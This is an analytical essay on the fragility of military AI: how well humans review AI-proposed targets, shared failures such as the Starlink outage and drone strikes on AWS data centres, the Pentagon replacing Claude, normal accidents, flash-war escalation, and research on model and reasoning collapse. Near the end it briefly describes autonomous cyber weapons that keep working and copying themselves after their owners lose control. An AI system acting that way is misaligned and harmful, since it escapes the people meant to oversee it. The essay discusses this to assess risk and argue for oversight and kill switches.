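Even when a human approves every strike, the number of wrong targets that get through depends on how good the review is. If a targeting program proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 40%, perhaps because they are tired or trust the program too much, let 30 through.

With N for the number of proposals, w for the share that are wrong and c for the share of errors that reviewers catch, the number of errors left is

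N × w × (1 − c)

More proposals therefore mean more errors, even if neither the program nor the reviewers get worse. If the program proposes 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, 250 are wrong, and reviewers who still catch 80% of the errors miss 50, as many as the original list contained before review. If the reviewers have to hurry and catch only 40%, they miss 150.

The example also assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that 20 of the original 50 errors are visible in the file and the other 30 come from outdated records that look consistent. A reviewer who has only the file can't catch any of those 30. The next table assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they have evidence for and work independently of each other.

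| Review | Visible errors left | Errors from old records left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| One reviewer with the file | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Two reviewers with the file | About 1 | 30 | About 31 |
| One reviewer with the file and a new image | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The second reviewer removes about three errors and the new image removes 24, so an army that responds to Minab by adding another reviewer may gain very little.

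### What a human check needs

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is reasonable, but human checks sometimes work. In the Chinese ship incident, officials found the chatbot's mistake before anyone boarded. A human check is a safeguard when the reviewer has the time and evidence to find an error and the authority to stop the strike.

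How long an army can spend checking a target depends on the target. A Patriot crew that waits too long may die, and a defender of automation can fairly argue that slow review also gets people killed. The school in Minab was a fixed building that had been on file for years. Delaying that strike by a day would have done little military harm, although planners who wanted to paralyse Iran's forces at once would have seen a disadvantage in delaying hundreds of strikes. They could have started with the sites that had the most recent records.

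As with the ship's cargo, the evidence should come from outside the system that made the proposal, and ideally a reviewer would study it before seeing the proposal. A reviewer who sees a new photograph without the label "naval facility" and describes a playground has judged it independently. If he had seen the label first, he might have mistaken the playground for a parade ground. This takes longer, so it suits fixed targets much better than incoming missiles.

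People are bad at finding rare things, and training has to account for this. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A more accurate targeting program can thus cause reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors, because they see fewer of them. Airport security services have the same problem, and insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. Military trainers could hide known schools and clinics in practice target lists. This would also measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which no armed force appears to publish. If a team found 40 of 50 hidden errors, its true rate would probably lie between about two thirds and nine tenths.

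Software can do some of the checking. Some targeting experts want it to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps, which could work well for a school with a business listing. A person familiar with the matter said Palantir's new function has already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many it missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An enemy who learns of such checks could list a missile base as a kindergarten. Staff may also come to rely too much on the new warnings, just as some relied on Maven for warnings it wasn't built to give.

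A simpler measure would be to give every target record an expiry date. An expired record would drop off the list until somebody had looked at a recent image, so a missed review would leave a visible gap. Cancian similarly advises reviewing target lists periodically. But thousands of records might expire just before a war, when commanders would be tempted to renew them all at once without checking the images.

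## Shared dependencies and failures that spread

An error in a shared source can mislead everybody who uses it, as the outdated record of the school in Minab did. Armed forces also share satellite networks, data centres and AI models, and losing one of these can stop many machines or offices at once.

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a component, model, supplier or network. Tight coupling means that each part of a system affects the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have little time to intervene. Either can occur without the other. A bad software update may stop a hundred drones that never communicate with each other. In a tightly coupled network, one drone's false alarm may reach the other 99 before anyone checks it.

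### Why a rare shared fault can be worse than frequent separate ones

Suppose a navy sends out 12 boats, and each fails on 5% of missions, independently of the others. At least one boat fails on 46% of missions, but six or more fail on only about one mission in 90,000. All 12 fail on about one mission in four quadrillion (0.05¹²).

Now suppose the boats never fail separately but share a software fault that stops all 12 on 1% of missions. Each boat fails a fifth as often as before, yet the navy loses the whole fleet about once in 100 missions. If the faults were independent, each boat would have to fail on 68% of missions for the navy to lose the whole fleet that often.

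If p is the probability that a boat fails independently and c is the probability of a shared fault, the probability of losing all n boats is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Buying more boats lowers pⁿ, the chance that they all fail independently, but doesn't change c, the chance that a shared fault stops them all. The Lattice boats that idled together in May 2025 probably had such a fault.

Most real fleets have both independent and shared faults. Engineers in the nuclear industry describe the mix with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each boat fails on 5% of missions and a tenth of those failures stop the whole fleet, the whole fleet stops about once in 200 missions. A test report that gave only the 5% figure would look the same for this fleet as for one with only independent faults.

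A total loss matters less if something else can do the job. If crewed ships can take over in four cases out of five, a shared fault that occurs once in 100 missions ruins only one mission in 500.

### The Starlink outage

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, failed worldwide. About two dozen boats lost their connection and drifted for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which draws on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Reuters mentions no second link that the operators could have used. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the test. Its chief information officer said the department's broad network uses several resilient systems, but those may not have helped these boats.

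Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy who destroyed a few would achieve little. But having many satellites doesn't help when software that the whole network needs fails. SpaceX blamed such a failure for another global outage in July 2025, which lasted about two and a half hours. If these were the only global outages that year, Starlink worked more than 99.9% of the time, yet an outage still stopped two dozen boats at once.

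The Navy had already run into a different problem with Starlink that April, when the network struggled to carry enough data for operators to control several boats and flying drones at the same time. A Navy safety report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. When boats compete for a limited connection, each additional boat makes a joint failure more likely, so a large fleet can be more fragile than a small one.

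An autonomous boat should be able to do something useful without a link. The Navy may have set these boats to idle when they lost contact. In a war, that rule would let an enemy stop the fleet by cutting the link. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap network available everywhere justify the risk. He is probably right if the boats can carry on by themselves for an hour, but nothing in the Navy's test suggests that they could.

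The Starlink network also depends on one company's decisions. Reuters reported in 2025 that SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, had unexpectedly cut off service for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory.

### Data centres within range of drones

Many AI models run in data centres, which an enemy can bomb. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third centre in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called it the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider.

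Cloud companies prepare for local accidents by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate data centres arranged so that if a fire disables one, customers' programs can continue in another. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because both zones were lost at once. Accidental fires rarely disable several data centres together, but an enemy can choose to attack several on the same day.

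Banking, payment and ride-sharing services went down. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Customers with copies of their data and programs in another part of the world could switch to those, but customers have to arrange these copies themselves.

The attacks' effect on military systems is unknown. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because of the US military work there. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American armed forces run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude on AWS, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected them. US forces continued their campaign against Iran, so the damage evidently didn't cripple them, though it could have caused smaller disruptions that nobody announced.

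### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tested its dependence on a single supplier. In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified networks. The choice of cloud provider had helped narrow the choice of model. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the only one partly because it was the easiest to deploy on AWS, which provides the largest part of the military's main cloud programme (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026).

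The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war against Iran began, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using its products. A formal order in March set the deadline at 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

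Defense One's sources expected replacing Claude to take from three months to more than a year. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models and check that a new model worked as the military expected. In Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Maven was especially difficult because many of its prompts and workflows came from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

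Some staff also delayed the process because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and one agency's chief information officer planned to wait, hoping for a settlement.

Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October, about five weeks after its deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael oversees the migration and has a reason to present it as a success, while the BBC's sources are anonymous. Both accounts could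 be partly true if some units switched much later than others.

Very little seems to have stopped in those seven months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and programmers lost a tool they liked. The military mainly avoided disruption by continuing to use Claude while it prepared the alternatives. If Claude had suddenly become unavailable, classified users might have had no comparable tool for three months, even on the most optimistic estimate.

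Michael had warned of a model that "stops working" in the middle of a mission, but in court the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still ruled for the Pentagon in September, by two to one, partly because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). On this evidence, a dispute with a supplier is more likely to leave the military with an ageing model than with one that stops working.

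The replacement took about seven months instead of the 12 to 18 that Saunders expected. The estimate may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have skipped some of the usual checks, but the published accounts don't show which. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, told the BBC that the long removal shows such models are "not just plug and play".

| Dependency | What stopped | For how long | Fallback |
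|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, August 2025 | About two dozen Navy test boats | Almost an hour | None reported |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Banking, payments and other civilian services; military effects undisclosed | At least ten days for some services | Copies elsewhere, for customers that had made them |
| Claude, February to October 2026 | Some data searches and programming work | About seven months to replace it | Continued use of Claude, manual work, then other models |

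The system with the shortest interruption in the table had the weakest fallback. Drifting for an hour does little harm in a test off California, but a boat adrift within range of enemy guns could be destroyed before the link returns.

### Normal accidents

A single fault or decision explains each of these cases, but accidents can also come from several small faults interacting. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and classified systems by two properties, tight coupling and interactive complexity. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can wait. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

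Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A stuck valve or a misleading light alone would not normally destroy a reactor.

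Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may fail to prevent them, because each device adds parts that can interact. He also saw a conflict in how to run such systems. Operators need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to follow procedures quickly and uniformly because it is tightly coupled.

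Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, applied the theory to autonomous weapons in *Army of None*. These weapons run complex software that nobody can test against everything an enemy might do. They also act quickly, and they have less slack without a human operator, who could hesitate when something looks odd. Scharre concludes that accidents are unavoidable in the long run, although good practice can make them rarer.

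Scharre adds that copies of a weapon share its flaws. A confused soldier may shoot at the wrong vehicle, but nearby soldiers will probably not make the same mistake at the same time. If a faulty weapon attacks one wrong target a minute and its operators need ten minutes to stop it, it will attack ten wrong targets, and 100 copies failing the same way will attack 1,000. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he therefore recommends judging a weapon partly by the damage it could do before people regain control.

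Shared flaws have already disabled military aircraft. In February 2007, a software fault caused a group of American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their communications while crossing the International Date Line. The fault was in ordinary software rather than AI, but it affected the whole formation because the fighters all met the same unusual condition at the same moment. None of them could guide the others, so they followed their tankers, a different type of aircraft, back to Hawaii.

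In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) extends the argument to nuclear decisions. An error in an intelligence tool could pass through connected systems and reach a president who doesn't know that AI produced it. Under stress, people may trust the output too much and act on it, and their actions then become input for other systems. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would take little effort and make errors easier to trace, but it wouldn't prevent them.

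One weakness of Perrow's theory as a basis for predictions is that it gives no probability, so a system that has run safely for 30 years doesn't refute it, because the accident may still be to come. The theory also fits some military AI better than the rest. It fits a swarm that shares targets automatically much better than a drone whose pilot picks one truck, because that drone is loosely coupled to everything else. In the Chinese ship incident, the hours between the report and the planned boarding gave officials enough slack to find the mistake.

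### Could automated forces escalate by themselves?

In the most alarming version of this worry, the machines of two opposing forces react to each other, and the fighting escalates faster than people can intervene. Scharre calls this a "flash war".

Two booksellers on Amazon provided a harmless example of the mechanism in 2011. Both offered *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268. The biologist Michael Eisen, who discovered the pattern, watched the higher price climb above $23 million.

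In general, if one side answers each action with a times as much force and the other answers with b times as much, the force after n rounds is

(a × b)ⁿ

times the original. The exchange dies down if a × b is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. At the booksellers' rate of growth, the force becomes 1,000 times as large in 29 rounds. That takes a month with one round a day and half a minute with one round a second.

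The bookseller who used 0.9983 had a reasonable rule of slightly undercutting the competition. The loop was unstable because of the other seller's multiplier. An army can likewise test its own software thoroughly, but it doesn't have the enemy's software to test it against.

This model leaves out a lot, including the limited supply of missiles and the time they take to fly. An army can also program its machines to stop at a fixed limit. For example, an automatic defence could shoot down incoming missiles at machine speed but need an officer's order to attack the launchers.

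Scharre and others often point to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large investor's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on the volume of trading, regardless of price. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, high-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading halted the fall, and most shares had recovered about 15 minutes later. Prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on a London trader who had placed fake orders, so the programs' interaction wasn't the only cause.

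The crash is good evidence that programs can produce a result within minutes that none of their owners wanted. A similar failure in war would be more dangerous in one respect, because nobody can pause both armies or undo a missile strike, whereas the exchange could pause trading for everybody and the authorities later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. But war is slower, since ships and missiles take minutes or hours to act and market programs take milliseconds, so the comparison is closest for cyberattacks.

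There appears to be no documented military case of opposing automated systems driving each other to escalate. The closest incidents involve a single system and a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The incident shows how valuable human delay can be, but no American automated system was responding to the Soviet one.

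War games provide some further support. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The players were people imagining how such systems would behave, so the game, like the crisis simulations with language models, is only suggestive evidence.

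Russia and Ukraine have used drones with some autonomy for several years without a flash war. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of that software controls just the last part of an attack and doesn't decide whether to widen the war. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Automated escalation is therefore a plausible risk if future forces let software decide whether to attack, but there is little evidence that current forces are close to it.

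### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic about what organisations can do to prevent accidents. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, where jets land within metres of fuel, bombs and other jets. Serious accidents were surprisingly rare, although Perrow's theory would predict disaster. The researchers credited constant practice, several people watching the same task, and a rule that let even junior sailors stop a landing if they saw danger.

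The US Navy's submarines have a similar record. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After losing the last of these, the USS Thresher, it introduced a strict inspection programme called SUBSAFE, and it has lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre himself treats this as proof that a military can manage dangerous technology well.

Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more near misses than the optimists would expect. In one, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other air bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made it sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards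 the runway and flashing his car's lights.

Perrow's supporters can cite the bear and the wiring, and their opponents can cite the officer in the car. Both are right, but the officer had time to drive, which he would not have had if software had responded in a second.

A military may also be unable to run AI the way it runs a carrier deck. Carrier crews repeat the same operation every day with equipment that changes slowly. AI models change every few months, and large wars are rare, so crews may have little practice with the version they take to war. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, depends on inspectors with the power to refuse a submarine, but the Pentagon has halved its operational testing office.

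### Spreading the risk and practising without the software

Running software on the boat, drone or ship itself removes the need for a constant connection, as terminal guidance does for attack drones. Daniels also mentions decision tools that help troops make sense of incomplete information. But running software locally protects only against losing the network, since 12 boats with identical software can still have the same bug.

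Using several suppliers protects against the loss of one. Michael now calls the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and the department has turned to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. He says Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok much faster. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. A second model is useful in an emergency only if the military has already certified it and connected it to the data. It should also run in a different cloud, or one attack could disable both models.

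Systems from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately for the same simple missile-defence task. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found a similar pattern. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, but the answers a commander gets from three chatbots still aren't independent.

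Militaries can also avoid updating every machine at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. If a navy updates three of its 12 boats and waits a week before updating the rest, a similar fault stops three boats instead of 12, but the other nine go without the improvement during that week. Waiting is a poor choice if the update fixes a weakness that the enemy is already using.

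The last resort is to do the work by hand, which takes practice. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS. A ship needs only a few people with that skill. Targeting is much harder to do manually once AI has been used to reduce staff. If an Army corps really can do with 20 people and Maven what used to take 2,000, those 20 people, working at the old pace, could do about 1% of the work without it.

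No army will keep 1,980 spare analysts, so commanders have to decide in advance which few targets those 20 people would work on. An exercise with Maven switched off for a day would show how many targets they can process by hand. Repeating it each year would show whether that number falls as people who remember the old methods retire.

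## Does fragility mean that collapse is near?

An Army corps that has replaced 2,000 people with 20 people and a computer program has little to fall back on if the program fails. That alone does not show that forces that rely on AI are about to collapse. People use "collapse" for at least five different events, and they often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

| What collapses | What happens | Has it happened to an armed force? |
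|---|---|---|
| A single system | It stops working for a time | Yes, repeatedly |
| The quality of a model | It declines because the training data came from other models | Not in any of the documented incidents |
| Accuracy on hard problems | A model that solves easy problems solves almost none of the harder ones | Shown only in laboratory tests |
| A programme | The customer cancels it | Yes |
| A force | It loses the ability to fight and doesn't regain it in time | No known case caused by AI |

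Only the last event would confirm a prediction that a military will collapse. Individual systems stop working all the time, and cancelling a programme may be a healthy sign that somebody noticed a failure and acted on it. The two kinds of collapse from laboratory research need more explanation.

### Models that learn from other models

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one, for several generations. The text got steadily worse, and when the ninth-generation model was given a passage about medieval church architecture, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

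When models are trained on images generated by earlier models, rare objects disappear first. Suppose one of 100 real images shows a rare missile launcher. A model trained on them generates 100 new images, each with a 1% chance of showing the launcher. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new images would have no examples of the launcher. If the launcher does appear in the new images, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next round.

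The result depends heavily on discarding the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the decline was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested the more realistic case in which developers add generated data to everything they already have, and the models did not collapse. The paper also proves that, for a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if new data is added to the old. However, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, though the model does not get worse.

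Armed forces have some reason to care about model collapse, since developers use synthetic images to make up for a shortage of real ones. Reports written by chatbots could also end up in the training data of later chatbots. But none of the documented military failures looks like model collapse. The record of the school in Minab, for example, was wrong because nobody updated it. Model collapse also takes several rounds of retraining, so engineers can catch it by testing every new version on the same set of real images. They need to keep those images and label generated material as synthetic.

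### Accuracy that falls to zero on harder puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported a different kind of collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

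Each model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, and models began to fail at about eight. Near that point they also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method did not help.

A steep drop of this kind doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with an independent probability p, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

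p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. The accumulation of small errors explains part of the result but probably not all of it. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 without one with ten, so the larger puzzle may have made even the early moves less accurate.

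Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models were given a score of zero for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. When he asked several of them for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they did very well, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

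The objection about River Crossing is correct, but the one about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so the solution for eight disks would take about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. He accepts that they failed well before the limit and thinks this was because they stopped early.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, settled part of this dispute by repeating both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the solution hardly mattered, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. A longer solution is also not necessarily harder to find, since the model easily took 100 pairs across the river when the boat held four people but struggled with five pairs when it held three.

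Newer models have raised the threshold but not removed it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of task and finds that performance still drops sharply as complexity rises, though GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro held out longest. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 stayed almost perfect on the longer problems in one proof task. GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly even on short ones.

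Tools make a bigger difference. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models work out a hidden logical formula one term at a time. To find the next term, a model had to calculate the combined effect of all the earlier ones and remove it from the data. Models found the next term less often as the number of earlier terms grew. Accuracy collapsed even for frontier models, though smaller models failed sooner. It did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

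Splitting up the work can help as well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a Tower of Hanoi with more than a million moves. They put each move to a language model as a separate question and repeated the question until one answer led every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

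pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If the model has a 99% chance of getting each step right and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance of solving a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake is about 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Somebody must first divide the task into tiny steps, though, and few military tasks come already divided that way. Voting also doesn't help with a step that the model usually gets wrong.

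None of these experiments tested a military system, and Shojaee and colleagues call their puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". A similar failure is conceivable in military planning, where a model that schedules refuelling correctly for five aircraft might produce an impossible schedule for 40. A headquarters could find that limit in peacetime by asking the model for larger and larger schedules and checking them with ordinary software. But the limit doesn't fall as time passes, so a model that can handle five aircraft today will still handle five next year unless somebody changes it.

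### Who predicts a collapse?

*The Pentagon AI First Strategy is a Guaranteed Way to Lose*, an undated opinion piece under the byline of a general news journalist, makes one of the more sweeping claims. It says that on the first day of a war with an equal opponent, the American military will be one that "forgets how to fight", because a single corrupted dataset or electromagnetic pulse could disable the whole force. The piece cites no test, document or incident. Even this prediction depends on a war, and the piece doesn't say when one will start.

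Researchers who document the weaknesses of military AI often warn about dangers other than imminent collapse. Browne and Bailey, for example, worry that armed forces will field systems that aren't ready. They propose five checks before deployment, covering the system's goals, test evidence, oversight, data and users. A model that passes can later become unready if its performance drifts or somebody retrains it, so they also want continued monitoring and a fallback or "kill switch".

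Dubber and Lazar describe a danger that is almost the opposite of collapse, in which autonomous cyber weapons keep working and copying themselves after their owners lose control of them. They worry much less about physical weapons, which run out of fuel and ammunition, and they compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident.

Other warnings rest on invented scenarios. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic imagines an AI system that labels an allied convoy as hostile with 92% confidence, and officers who abort a strike on it at the last moment. If the strike had gone ahead, Ruzic argues, trust in AI would have collapsed across the alliance, joint operations would have stopped, and the pause would have amounted to a strategic defeat.

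The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were a similar case with a milder result. They killed three allied airmen, and according to the article, the resulting friction took months to resolve. But the coalition kept fighting, Baghdad fell a week after the second shootdown, and Patriot is still in service. The article argues that a modern flaw would be present in every copy of the model, which is a fair reason to expect a longer pause. It isn't evidence that such an incident is near, and the article doesn't claim it is. The article's purpose is to argue for better testing and for giving commanders clear authority to switch a system off.

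### The argument for an imminent collapse

The case for an imminent collapse is therefore best treated as a reconstruction from points that different critics make:

1. Military AI fails when conditions differ from those in which it was tested.
2. War produces such conditions.
3. The failures spread to other systems or go unnoticed.
4. Armed forces cannot function without the systems.
5. They will not correct the failures, fall back on something else or withdraw the systems in time.

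The premises are about what would happen in a demanding war, so they don't support the conclusion that forces that depend on AI will collapse soon. That conclusion also requires a reason to expect such a war shortly, or a claim that present wars are demanding enough.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true. Somebody who is 80% confident of each, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident of all five. Similar arithmetic can make a small risk look serious. If the chance of a collapse in any one year is 2%, the chance over ten years is about 18%. That could justify spending a lot on precautions, although the collapse wouldn't be near in any ordinary sense.

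### Do failures spread far enough?

There is good evidence that military AI fails in untested conditions. For example, the missile recognition program was confident and wrong, and Maven had trouble with snow. War produces such conditions, partly because enemies create them on purpose. Steckler reports that China is said to be training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Waymo's driverless taxis need remote human operators to guide them through difficult situations even in peacetime, on roads the company has checked.

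A collapse would require many systems to fail together, and different systems have different weaknesses. Snow that interferes with a camera doesn't affect a chatbot, and a jammer that stops a radio-controlled drone doesn't stop one on a fibre-optic cable. An enemy who wanted to disable everything at once would have to find several weaknesses and keep them secret until the attack.

Some failures spread, as when the Starlink outage stopped two dozen boats, and others go unnoticed, as with the outdated record of the school, but few do both. When a whole fleet stops, everybody notices within minutes. A wrong label that goes unnoticed for years can kill many people without reducing a force's ability to fight.

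The exception is a shared fault that stays hidden in peacetime and then disables many units when they first meet unusual conditions. The F-22 fault at the International Date Line was of this kind, as was the imaginary drone B's problem with snow. Such faults are the best reason to take the argument seriously. Nobody can say how many of them military AI contains, because the only way to find them is to test the systems in untried conditions.

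### Can forces function without AI?

In August 2026, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examined why the American military adopts AI so slowly. His findings are the best evidence against the idea that armed forces can't function without AI. He describes most current systems as narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

Drones with real autonomy are still uncommon. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. It delivered hundreds, too few for their failure to disarm the United States. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine.

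Ukraine depends on drones far more, and uses roughly 9,000 a day. "We only stand thanks to drone pilots", a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025 because people still outperform fully autonomous systems. If all the AI on Ukrainian drones stopped working tomorrow, many more drones would miss their targets. That would hurt Ukraine's defense, but most pilots could keep flying much as they did in 2023.

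Dependence on AI is greater in targeting. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war against Iran, or about 340 a day. At 100 a day, processing that many targets would have taken at least 130 days.

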